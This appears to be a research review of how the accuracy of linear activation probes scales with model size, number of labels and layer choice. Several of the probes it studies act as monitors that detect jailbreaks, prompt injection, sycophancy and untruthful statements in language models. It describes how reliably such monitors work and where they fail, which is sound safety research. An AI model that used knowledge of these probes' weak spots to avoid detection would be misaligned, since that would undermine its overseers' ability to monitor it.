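The last-token probe is better with few labels, and the all-layer probe is better with many. The all-layer probe first does better at 10,000 labels on the 14B, 32B and 72B models, and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its lead in AUROC is 0.08 on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. Reading every layer apparently provides something that the single-layer probe can get from a large model but not from a small one.

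The measured benefit of model size therefore depends on the probe. On truth, α is 0.279 for the last-token probe and 0.216 for the all-layer probe. The last-token probe has the higher α in 22 of the 30 combinations of task and family. So a study that used only single-layer probes would tend to find a larger effect of size than one that used all-layer probes.

### Differences between families and tasks

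Probe error falls as models get larger in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe. With the all-layer probe, α ranges from 0.04 to 0.63. The following table gives the values for the truth task.

| Family | Models | Largest ÷ smallest | α | Fall in error per doubling | B | Half-way labels at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | 24% | 404 | 140 |
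| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | 21% | 1,252 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | 14% | 3,427 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | 11% | 2,848 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | 7% | 1,449 | 510 |

An 8B model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family would need about a ninth as many labels to get half-way as an 8B model in its earlier Qwen2.5 family. Model size alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a model's probe will perform, even among models from the same developer.

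The tasks differ just as much within Qwen2.5.

| Task | α | Fitted error at 0.5B | Fitted error at 72B | Growth in size that halves the error | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.412 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 5-fold | 112 |
| Sycophancy | 0.411 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 5-fold | 1,326 |
| Truth | 0.216 | 0.171 | 0.058 | 25-fold | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.207 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 28-fold | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.189 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 39-fold | 111 |
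| Policy violation | 0.162 | 0.145 | 0.064 | 72-fold | 2,388 |

General harm and jailbreak use largely the same requests, but the fitted error at 72B is almost eight times as high when a jailbreak surrounds or encodes them. The law for plain harmful requests would therefore greatly underestimate the error of a monitor that must handle jailbreaks.

Of the six tasks, policy violation fits the law worst. The Qwen2.5 models fall 0.016 from the fitted line on average, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the other five tasks. Policy violation also has the flattest slopes, with α below 0.1 in three of the five model families. On Gemma-4, where α is 0.04, doubling model size cuts the error by less than 3%. Wu and Wei suspect the cause is noise in the labels, which come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language model judgements.

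On policy violation, the 0.5B model's error is above the line and the 3B model's is below it, as we would expect if the error fell quickly at first and then began to level off. Label noise would make the error level off this way, but two models are not much evidence, and the low value at 3B could be chance.

It is less clear why the tasks need such different numbers of labels. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and estimated how many were needed to reach half of the eventual gain in AUROC. On Gemma-3-27B, the median was 22 conversations for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for detecting harmful replies, and 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction.

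When the training conversations were of the same kind as the test conversations, the medians were only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. Instruction following covered six kinds of case, including unjustified refusals and contradictions of a document the user supplied, and a probe trained on one kind worked less well on the rest. A probe trained on a mixture of all six needed about five times as many examples as one trained only on the kind being tested.

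Something similar may be happening with truth, which has the highest B of the six tasks. The test relations never appear in training, so a probe trained on, say, birthplaces has to work on marriages too. This can't be the full explanation, because the sycophancy dataset also splits training and test data by relation, and its B is lower than that of jailbreak, which splits them only by individual pair.

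Checkervarty found that the probed model made little difference to the number of examples needed. The model, the generator of the training data and the detail of its prompt together accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the logarithm of this number, while the concept and the test set accounted for 42–45%. In Wu and Wei's results, by contrast, size matters about as much as the task. The half-way point on truth differs 34-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, and B varies 31-fold between tasks. Checkervarty used only four models, from 1B to 27B parameters and all from different families, so other differences between the models could easily have obscured the effect of size.

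### The range of sizes needed to estimate a slope

A slope estimated from two models of similar size is very sensitive to either model's quirks. If the larger model's measured error is 10% too high, the estimate of α is too low by 0.14 when that model is twice the size of the smaller one, 0.04 when it is ten times the size, and 0.02 when it is 147 times the size.

On truth, Wu and Wei's fits to groups of adjacent Qwen2.5 models show the same sensitivity for both kinds of probe.

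| Models in the run | Largest ÷ smallest | α, all-layer probe | α, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9–3.1 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| 3 | 4.3–6.2 | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.34 |
| 4 | 9.5–15.4 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.22 to 0.33 |
| 5 | 21–30 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| 6 | 47–66 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| 7 | 147 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

A researcher who compares only two models could conclude that probes do slightly worse on larger models, or that doubling model size cuts probe error by a third. Every run with three or more models shows an improvement, and the estimates stabilize once the largest model is about ten times the size of the smallest.

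Only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 span that much. The α values for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 fall within the range that Qwen2.5 gives over similarly narrow spans, so those families may not really improve more slowly. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 have a higher α than any Qwen2.5 run of comparable span, which makes their faster improvement more believable.

Repeating the runs with new random seeds doesn't solve this problem, because in Wu and Wei's study a seed changes which training examples the probe gets while the language model stays the same. Their 90% interval for α on Qwen2.5, from 0.205 to 0.225, therefore covers only the variation between seeds, not how much α would change if Alibaba trained the seven models again. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), a study of fitting scaling laws to language models' performance, recommends training more models of different sizes rather than more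 seeds at the same size. It also found that adding a larger model to a fit can make the predictions worse, because individual large models vary so much.

### Models with the same number of layers

Larger models usually have more layers, so a trend with size could really be a trend with depth. This is a particular concern for the all-layer probe. The three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers help separate the two: Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Qwen3.5-0.8B and 2B (24 layers each), and Qwen3.5-4B and 9B (32 layers each).

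Across the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error averaged about 30% lower on the larger model of each pair. Wu and Wei's size law predicts the same reduction from the parameter counts alone. The 40% reduction for the last-token probe is also close to the law's prediction. Models can therefore become easier to probe without extra layers. The comparison doesn't isolate parameter count, because Qwen2.5-7B, for example, is also wider than the 1.5B model, which gives the probe more weights.

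Reaching an error of 0.15 on jailbreaks takes 61,000 labels with Qwen2.5-7B and 23,000 with the 3B model. The two models need almost the same number of labels on general harm, sycophancy and prompt injection, and the 7B model does clearly better only on policy violation. The 7B model has eight fewer layers than the 3B model, which might explain its poor results.

But when Wu and Wei predicted the error at the largest number of labels from both parameters and layers, more layers were associated with slightly higher error. Depth might still help a probe learn from fewer labels, or something in this one model's training may have made it harder to probe. A lack of layers can't explain the setback at 32B, because that model has more layers than the 14B one. The 32B setback appears only when probing for truth.

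### Whether the error levels off

The size law sets no lower limit on probe error, so if it held at every size, a large enough model would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The label law implies that this would happen even with 32 labels, though getting halfway there on truth would take a Qwen2.5 model with about 11 trillion parameters.

Earlier work on image models found limits. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained image classifiers with up to two billion parameters and fitted linear probes to them with ten labelled images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The error followed

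E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where *C* is the computing power spent on training, *d* allows for the smallest models doing better than a pure power law would suggest, and *c* is an error that no amount of computing power removes. The largest models had already started to fall behind a pure power law.

Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 4,800 experiments with image models of ten million to ten billion parameters. As the models got better at their training task, linear classifiers fitted to their activations for other tasks improved less and less. On many of those tasks, the fitted curves approached an accuracy well below 100%.

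To look for such a limit in their own results, Wu and Wei fitted two other formulas that include a constant like *c*. One of them is

E(N, D) = c + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Both formulas gave *c* = 0 on five of the six Qwen2.5 tasks. The highest value was 0.002, on policy violation. Between 0.5B and 72B parameters, with up to a million labels, there is almost no sign of a limit.

The number of labels may explain some of the disagreement with the image studies. Abnar and colleagues found that the remaining error fell when the classifier had more labelled examples per class and also depended on which dataset the model was trained on, so errors in the test labels can't be its only cause. They used at most 25 examples per class in these fits, while Wu and Wei's tasks have two classes and up to a million labels.

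The choice of layer may also matter. Abnar and colleagues normally used the top layer, but a lower layer did as well or better on the image tasks where accuracy levelled off early, such as classifying microscope images of bowel tissue. Wu and Wei selected the layer for their last-token probe from several depths, and the last layer was not the best in any Qwen2.5 model.

The training method could be another factor. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compared image models trained only on pictures with CLIP models, which learn from pictures and text together. On questions about images, the picture-only models kept improving from one billion to seven billion parameters, while CLIP levelled off at moderate sizes. This result measures how well the models supported question answering, not the error of linear probes.

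A fitted limit of zero does not rule out a small positive limit. Suppose the error for truth on Qwen2.5 really approached 0.02 as model size grew. A curve with this limit can match the size law at 0.5B and 72B and differ from it by at most about 0.004 in between. The measured errors with a million labels scatter around the size law by up to 0.012, so it would be hard to tell the two curves apart from these measurements. The curves would still be close at 700B parameters, where the size law gives an error of 0.036 and the curve with a limit of 0.02 gives 0.040.

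*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows the same difficulty with actual training runs. Its scaling laws, each fitted to 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, agreed well near the data but gave very different values for the error that would remain at unlimited size. Such estimates aren't reliable until the curve has visibly started to flatten. Wu and Wei's uncertainty ranges allow a limit of up to 0.023 on policy violation and 0.033 on prompt injection, each under one of the two formulas. Their results are good evidence that probes keep improving up to 72B parameters, but give little indication of where the improvement would end.

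### The same model at earlier stages of training

The OLMo-3 checkpoints can also be used to compare the effects of training and size. These are the errors of Wu and Wei's last-token probe with a million labels.

| Stage of pre-training | Error on truth, OLMo-3 7B | Error on truth, OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
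| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The 32B model early in training is harder to probe than the 7B model at the end of stage 1. The later stages cut the error by about 30% in both models, and at the end of stage 1 the 32B model's error is about 30% lower than the 7B model's. In this family, the last part of pre-training therefore reduces a truth probe's error about as much as making the model four times as large. More training doesn't always help, since the 7B model's error rises slightly between stage 2 and the release.

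This complicates comparisons between families. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) followed a truth probe through the training of Pythia-6.9B and obtained only modest scores at the end, consistent with other reports that the Pythia models had too little training for their size. If a developer trains some sizes in a family more or better than others, that will also change the slope, and a fit to parameter counts alone will attribute the difference to size. Wu and Wei suggest that a future law should include both model size and training length.

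## Comparisons of model sizes on single concepts

Most other comparisons of model sizes cover one kind of concept and use far fewer labels than the million that Wu and Wei used. In several of them, probe scores rise steadily with model size. In one, scores jump between two small models and then barely change, and a few measurements show no clear trend. These differences come partly from the concepts, but also from the choice of score, the range of model sizes and the mixing of model families.

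### Place, time and truth in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude, or an event's date, from a language model's activations on the name alone. They used three base models from Meta's Llama-2 family and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Their six datasets have about 20,000 to 40,000 names each. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

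| What the probe predicts | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Gain, 7B to 70B | Fall in unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.030 | 25% |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.065 | 32% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.140 | 18% |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.050 | 23% |
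| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.097 | 46% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 42% |

R² rises with each increase in model size on every dataset. These probes all use the layer at 60% of depth, so the 70B model didn't benefit from having more layers to choose from.

The New York dataset consists largely of schools, churches, bridges and other places that few texts mention, so Gurnee and Tegmark expected its scores to be low. If larger models are easier to probe because they know more facts, obscure places should gain the most from size. New York's R² rises almost five times as much as the world dataset's, which supports this explanation. But the share of variance left unexplained falls by only 18% for New York, the smallest reduction among the six datasets, which counts against it.

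For places worldwide, the size trend disappears when Gurnee and Tegmark measure proximity error instead of R². Proximity error is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction, so random predictions would score 0.5. Averaged over countries, it is 0.071 at 7B, 0.068 at 13B and 0.071 at 70B. R² squares each error, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent count heavily, and the 70B model may mainly make fewer of these mistakes. Averaging by country also gives small countries as much weight as large ones. On the other five datasets, proximity error falls by 11% to 29% between 7B and 70B.

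Gurnee and Tegmark then left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The proximity error on the missing countries was more than twice as high, and again had no trend with model size (0.170, 0.156 and 0.164). The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the models represent location and that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude. Using a larger model apparently doesn't help the probe generalise that conversion to missing countries.

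In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the same three models to test whether a truth probe trained on one topic works on another. The statements were short and uncontroversial, on topics such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Probes on the larger models generalised better. Probes trained on number comparisons in the 13B and 70B models correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words with each of three training methods.

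Plots of the number comparisons suggest why. Marks and Tegmark projected the activations onto their two directions of greatest variation. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, so a probe trained on one kind would tend to get the other backwards. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along the same direction. The plots show only the two most prominent directions, so a trained probe might still find a weaker truth direction in the 7B model.

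Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models used these directions. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", with 0 for no effect and 1 for full confidence that the statement was true. For logistic regression trained on statements about cities, the effect rose from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model. For mean-difference probes trained on the same statements, it fell from 0.77 to 0.58. Whether the larger model appears to rely more on its truth direction therefore depends on the type of probe.

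### Problem difficulty in 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for how hard a problem is. Many are the same few Llama and Qwen models with different post-training. The problems came from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), the programming contest site Codeforces, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The difficulty ratings are based on human performance for AMC and Codeforces, and on language model performance for GSM8K.

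They scored each probe by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order. They took each model's best score over all layers and several token positions, and fitted

1 − ρ = C × N^(−α)

This has the same form as Wu and Wei's size law, with the gap to a perfect correlation in place of probe error.

| Problems | Ratings from | Best ρ | α | Fall in the gap per tenfold increase in size |
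|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | People | 0.81 | 0.066 | 14% |
| AMC | People | 0.88 | 0.045 | 10% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.020 | 5% |

These slopes are shallow, and the models scatter widely around them. Model size accounts for 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12% on GSM8K. On AMC, an α of 0.045 implies that the gap shrinks by only about 16% between 1.5B and 72B parameters. Lugoloobi and Russell describe AMC scores as improving from 0.82 to 0.89 as models grow, which would shrink the gap by 39%, so most of the difference between the worst and best models must come from something other than size.

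Choosing the best layer may have increased the slopes, because Lugoloobi and Russell chose it using the same cross-validation scores that they reported, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. The small number of labels could have reduced the slopes. Lugoloobi and Russell sampled 500 training problems per dataset and trained on 400 at a time. For the all-layer probe on truth, Wu and Wei's label law implies that 400 labels would give an α of about 0.11 between 0.5B and 72B parameters, half the value with plentiful labels.

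Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other language models. Noisy ratings could produce the same pattern. If errors in the GSM8K ratings prevented any probe from scoring above 0.65, an improvement from 0.55 to 0.57 would close 20% of the distance to the best possible score, but only 4% of the distance to 1. The GSM8K problems also differ from the others and probably cover a narrower range of difficulty. Rating the same problems for both kinds of difficulty would separate these explanations.

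### Spelling, with and without a question

In experiments on spelling, Acharya and colleagues found both a flat trend and a rising one in the same models and on the same words. They put each word into a neutral sentence, such as *The word "cat" appears in this sentence*, and into a question prompt, such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*. They probed the word's tokens in the neutral sentence and the final token of each prompt. The scores below are the probe's accuracy minus that of the best predictor that uses only simple properties of the word.

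A word's own tokens encode its first, last and most frequent letter in all 16 models, but larger models do not encode them reliably better. The correlation between this word-level score and the logarithm of model size is 0.47 for the last letter (*p* = 0.066), −0.05 for the most frequent letter and −0.16 for the first. Much of the information is already in the tokens' starting vectors, which account for 73% of the score for the last letter.

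Sixteen models are too few to rule out a moderate trend. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.53 to 0.46 for the correlation of −0.05, and from about −0.03 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.47. The second interval is compatible with a strong rise.

At the final token of the question, the correlation with model size is 0.73 for the last letter and 0.72 for the most frequent letter. To isolate the effect of asking the question, Acharya and colleagues subtracted the score at the end of the neutral sentence from the score at the end of the question. The difference grew with model size on all four tasks where the question mattered most, and the growth came from layers in the second half of the network. In the first quarter of the network, probe accuracy for the last letter averaged 0.75 and was no higher in larger models.

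In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, probes for a word's last letter score lower at the final token of the question (0.257) than at the word itself (0.307). In Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, they score higher at the final token (0.434) than at the word (0.344). With each tenfold increase in model size, the final token's score rises relative to the word's by 0.091 for the last letter and by 0.129 for the most frequent letter.

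The larger models might be computing the letter, combining information from several tokens of the word, or converting information they already have into a form that a linear probe can decode more easily. Acharya and colleagues' measurements can't distinguish these explanations. But because both comparisons use the same words, labels and models, the difference in trend must come from the prompt and the position of the probe. Probing only the word would have shown no reliable effect of model size on how well spelling can be decoded.

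### A jump between two Pythia models

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed for information that exists only in the prompt. Each prompt assigns a task to each of six entities, adds distracting text, and then asks for one entity's task. The pairing of an entity with its task is called a binding. The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so nothing a model learned about an entity in training could reveal the answer. A probe that could identify the six tasks in the prompt but not their pairings would be right one time in six, an accuracy of 0.167.

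One study trained logistic regression probes on the middle layer of five Pythia models. In the fully trained 160M and 410M models, probe accuracy was at or barely above 0.167. In the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, it was between 0.65 and 0.71.

More layers can't explain the jump, because the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model. The 1B model's residual stream is twice as wide, at 2,048 entries instead of 1,024. Between the same two widths, Xu found a change in how Pythia models arrange their activations. That may be a coincidence, since Xu found the change in the late layers and these probes read a middle one.

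The small models may still represent the binding at some other layer, despite the near-chance accuracy. The choice of layer can matter a lot, since accuracy in the 1.4B model differs by 0.317 between the best layer and the last. The probes on small models may also have needed more training examples. For truth probes, Wu and Wei's label law gives the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B a near-chance error of 0.475 with 400 labels, but a much lower error with more labels. Training the 410M probe on increasing numbers of trials, and at several layers, would show whether the jump is real.

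The models' own answers also stop improving over part of this range. Before any steering in Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, the fully trained 1.4B model answered 32.3% of held-out trials correctly, and the 6.9B model answered 32.1% correctly. The flat probe scores above 1B may therefore reflect a real lack of progress on this task.

Results from a second family, OLMo-2, look different. Probe accuracy ended at 2.33 times the baseline in the 1B model, 1.20 times in the 7B model and 1.58 times in the 13B model, where the baseline is one in *K* for a prompt with *K* pairs. These results are too uncertain to count for or against a plateau, or to show that bindings are easiest to read in the smallest model. The 7B results stop after 34 billion tokens of training, and the public release lacks the code that produced all the OLMo-2 results. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that readers therefore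 can't check how the trials were built or how the layer was chosen, and they treat the results as descriptive only.

### Gains as a share of the remaining error

Wu and Wei convert AUROC into probe error so that gains near the maximum score stay visible. The other scores can be converted in the same way, to their distance from a perfect score.

| Concept | Score | Models | Fall in distance to a perfect score per tenfold increase in size |
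|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | R² | Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 46% |
| Truth | AUROC | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | 39% |
| Places worldwide | R² | Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 25% |
| Bindings | Accuracy | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | At most 20% |
| Places in New York City | R² | Llama-2, 7B to 70B | 18% |
| Difficulty, Codeforces | Spearman's ρ | 60 models, several families | 14% |
| Difficulty, GSM8K | Spearman's ρ | 60 models, several families | 5% |

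The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because halving the distance means something different for each score. They are more useful for checking the shape of a trend. For bindings, the largest improvement that fits the reported range is from 0.65 at 1B to 0.71 at 6.9B, which would cut the error from 0.35 to 0.29 (an α of about 0.10). The apparent plateau is therefore compatible with slow, continuing improvement at about the rate for places in New York.

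The jump is still there after the conversion. Between 410M and 1B, the error on bindings falls from about 0.83 to 0.35 or less, which gives an α of roughly 1. A power law with one exponent can't fit both parts of the curve. However, accuracy counts only the probe's first choice, and a measure that also gives credit for ranking the right task second might rise more gradually.

A study can only find trends within the range of model sizes it tests. Neither Marks and Tegmark's comparison nor the Llama-2 results on place and time include a model below 7B, so neither could have detected a jump at smaller sizes like the one in Pythia. Ravulapalli and Chadha found both a steep rise up to 1B and an almost flat line beyond it only because they tested models on both sides of that size.

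### One family or several pooled together

Comparisons that pool model families can give a misleading slope even when every probe score is accurate. Suppose family A was trained on little data, and its 1B and 4B models have probe errors of 0.20 and 0.16. Family B was trained on much more data, and its 10B and 40B models have errors of 0.10 and 0.08. Within each family, a model four times as large has 20% less error, so α is 0.16. A single line fitted to all four models gives an α of 0.26. If the families swapped sizes but kept the same errors, so that B had the 1B and 4B models and A had the 10B and 40B models, the pooled α would be −0.18. Larger models would then appear harder to probe, although α within each family would still be 0.16.

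Gurnee and Tegmark probed six Pythia models as well as Llama-2 models and found a striking gap between the two families. They suspected that training data caused the gap, since Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, and they reported the rest of their results for Llama-2 alone. If they had pooled the two families, part of the advantage from Llama-2's training would have looked like an effect of model size.

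Lugoloobi and Russell estimate their slopes from pooled models, and their results show signs of the same problem. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B has the third-best score on Codeforces, 0.757, ahead of Qwen2.5 models four times its size. The 70B Llama model scores 0.812. The two Llama scores give an α of 0.12, almost twice the pooled value of 0.066, but a single pair is weak evidence, especially when both models are among the top three.

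Post-training can also matter more than size. Three versions of Qwen2.5-32B with further training for programming or related tasks scored 0.05 to 0.06 lower on Codeforces than the instruction-tuned version. At a score of about 0.75, the pooled slope predicts a gain of only about 0.02 when going from a 7B model to a 32B one.

Acharya and colleagues checked for this by estimating how the effect of asking a question grows with model size while allowing each family its own average level. The slope was about the same as when they pooled all the models. They also resampled whole families, and the 95% intervals excluded zero on all four tasks. This makes their late, question-driven signal the best-supported size trend among the pooled comparisons. However, the size ranges within families are narrow, since two of the seven families have only one model and the widest, Qwen3, runs from 0.6B to 8B.

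## Layer sweeps: whether the best layer stays at the same relative depth

Researchers run a layer sweep to find out where in a model a concept is easiest to read. They train a separate probe at every layer on the same labelled examples, score all the probes on the same test set and plot the scores against relative depth. One pass through the model supplies the activations for every layer, but they take up a lot of space, which is one reason to test only a few depths. For 100,000 examples with one token each, a full sweep produces about 2 billion numbers on Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 66 billion on the 72B model, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

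In Qwen2.5, the best layer for a truth probe stays between 64% and 80% of the model's depth from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Most of the other evidence covers narrower size ranges, and some accuracy curves are so flat across layers that the exact best layer means little.

### Three summaries of one curve

The peak layer is the layer with the highest score. The first layer near the peak is the earliest one whose score comes within some tolerance of the highest, such as 0.01 AUROC. A weighted average takes every layer into account:

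average layer = sum of (layer × score above chance) / sum of (score above chance)

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) swept ten depths in three instruction-tuned models. One probe predicted whether an answer to a question was true. Another, applied at the end of a question about an obscure fact, predicted whether the model would answer correctly in any of six attempts. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

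| Layer | True answer | Answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.782 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.902 |
| 12 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.918 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.919 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.919 |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.917 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.921 |

The probe for whether an answer is true peaks at layer 14 (44% of depth), and the probe for whether a question is answerable peaks at layer 28 (88%). This gap is weak evidence that the model computes answerability later than truth, because the answerability curve is almost flat from layer 12 onwards. If layer 28 had scored 0.918 instead of 0.921, the peak would have moved to layer 18 or 20. The 95% interval for layer 28 runs from 0.913 to 0.929, which is wider than the range of scores from layer 14 up.

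The first layer within 0.01 of the peak is layer 12 for both concepts. This measure is steadier than the peak layer, but it depends on the tolerance, and tightening it to 0.005 gives layers 12 and 16. The weighted average layers are 15.5 and 15.9. They are stable mainly because they barely respond to the shape of the curve. A completely flat curve would give 15.4, the average of the ten layer numbers tested.

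A study that reports only peak layers can find large shifts between models even when little has changed. The first layer with near-peak accuracy is usually more informative, provided the study also reports how much lower accuracy is at other layers.

### Truth in seven Qwen2.5 models

Wu and Wei ran their last-token probe for truth at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 100,000 labels. The fifth column of the table shows the result of applying the smallest model's best relative depth, two thirds, to the other six models.

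| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layer at two thirds of depth | Extra probe error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 16 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 19 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 24 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 19 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 32 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 43 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 53 | 0.018 |

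Predictions from a layer sweep of the 0.5B model alone fall within three layers of the best layer in every model up to 32B, but the prediction for the 72B model is 11 layers too early.

Two comparisons suggest that the best layer depends mainly on how many layers a model has, rather than on its parameter count. The 7B model has about five times as many parameters as the 1.5B model but the same number of layers, and its best layer is only one layer later. The 32B model is as wide as the 14B model but has 16 more layers, and its best layer is 14 layers later.

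The relative depth of the best layer rises slightly with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count is 0.54, which is not significant with seven models, and the correlation falls to 0.15 without the 72B model. We can't tell whether that model's peak at 80% depth is the start of a trend or a quirk of one model without sweeps of other models that large. If the 72B curve is flat near its top, the peak could also have landed at 80% by chance.

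In their main experiments, Wu and Wei chose the last-token probe's layer from 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of depth. Every best layer in the full sweep lies within about two layers of one of these candidates, so the coarse grid is unlikely to have skewed the size law much by favouring small or large models.

### What a wrong layer costs

The penalty for using the last layer shrinks in absolute terms as models grow, although not at every step, but it stays about the same relative to the probe's error. With a million labels, the last-token probe's error is about 0.26 on the 0.5B model and 0.06 on the 72B model, and the penalty measured in the sweep is roughly 30% of each. The sweep used fewer labels, so its true percentages are probably a little lower. Under the size law for this probe, a 30% increase in error is about what would result from moving to a model two and a half times smaller. That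 is a large loss, and choosing a better layer avoids it without adding compute at run time.

Probing the last layer is a fairly extreme mistake, but Sadeghi and Becker tested a more reasonable guess. Before looking at any results, they chose a layer at 0.44 of depth in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They then tested ten depths on three concepts: whether an answer is true, the sentiment of reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and whether a question is answerable. Averaged over the three concepts, the chosen layer was the best in Llama, within 0.003 AUROC of the best in Qwen, and within 0.002 in Gemma. The largest gap for any single concept was 0.006.

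These small gaps are larger in relative terms when expressed as probe error (1 − AUROC). For true answers in Qwen, AUROC is 0.961 at the chosen layer and 0.966 at the best layer, so the error is about 15% higher at the chosen layer. For answerable questions in Llama, it is about 8% higher. Sadeghi and Becker picked the best probe direction at each layer using the same data on which they reported results. When they instead picked it on one held-out set and tested it on another, the chosen layer was still within 0.006 AUROC of the best for every concept and model.

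Probing too early a layer increases error more than probing too late a layer. For true answers in Gemma, the error is 0.029 at the best layer, 0.051 at seven eighths of the model's depth and 0.179 at one eighth. Wu and Wei's curves show the same pattern. At every model size, the first layer is close to chance, with an error of 0.40 to 0.48, while the last layer is worse than the best layer but not close to chance.

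Unlike probe performance, the effect of steering varies widely across layers. Sadeghi and Becker added the mean-difference direction for truth to Llama's activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. The effect was 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14 and only 0.011 at layer 28, where the probe's AUROC was still 0.937. For sentiment the pattern was reversed, and layer 28 gave the largest effect. A developer who chose a steering layer from a probing curve could easily pick one where steering does almost nothing.

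### Concept depth

Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers, an idea they called "concept depth". They trained a probe at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5B to 14B parameters. The nine yes-or-no datasets covered facts, such as which country a city is in; emotion and tone, such as sentiment and sarcasm; and reasoning, such as whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

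Probes for cities, sentiment and sarcasm improved sharply by the middle layers. Probes for counterfactual statements, coin flips and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning) improved in later layers or never did well. But Jin and colleagues sorted the datasets into easy and complex partly by how early a probe succeeded on them, so complexity and depth are partly linked by definition.

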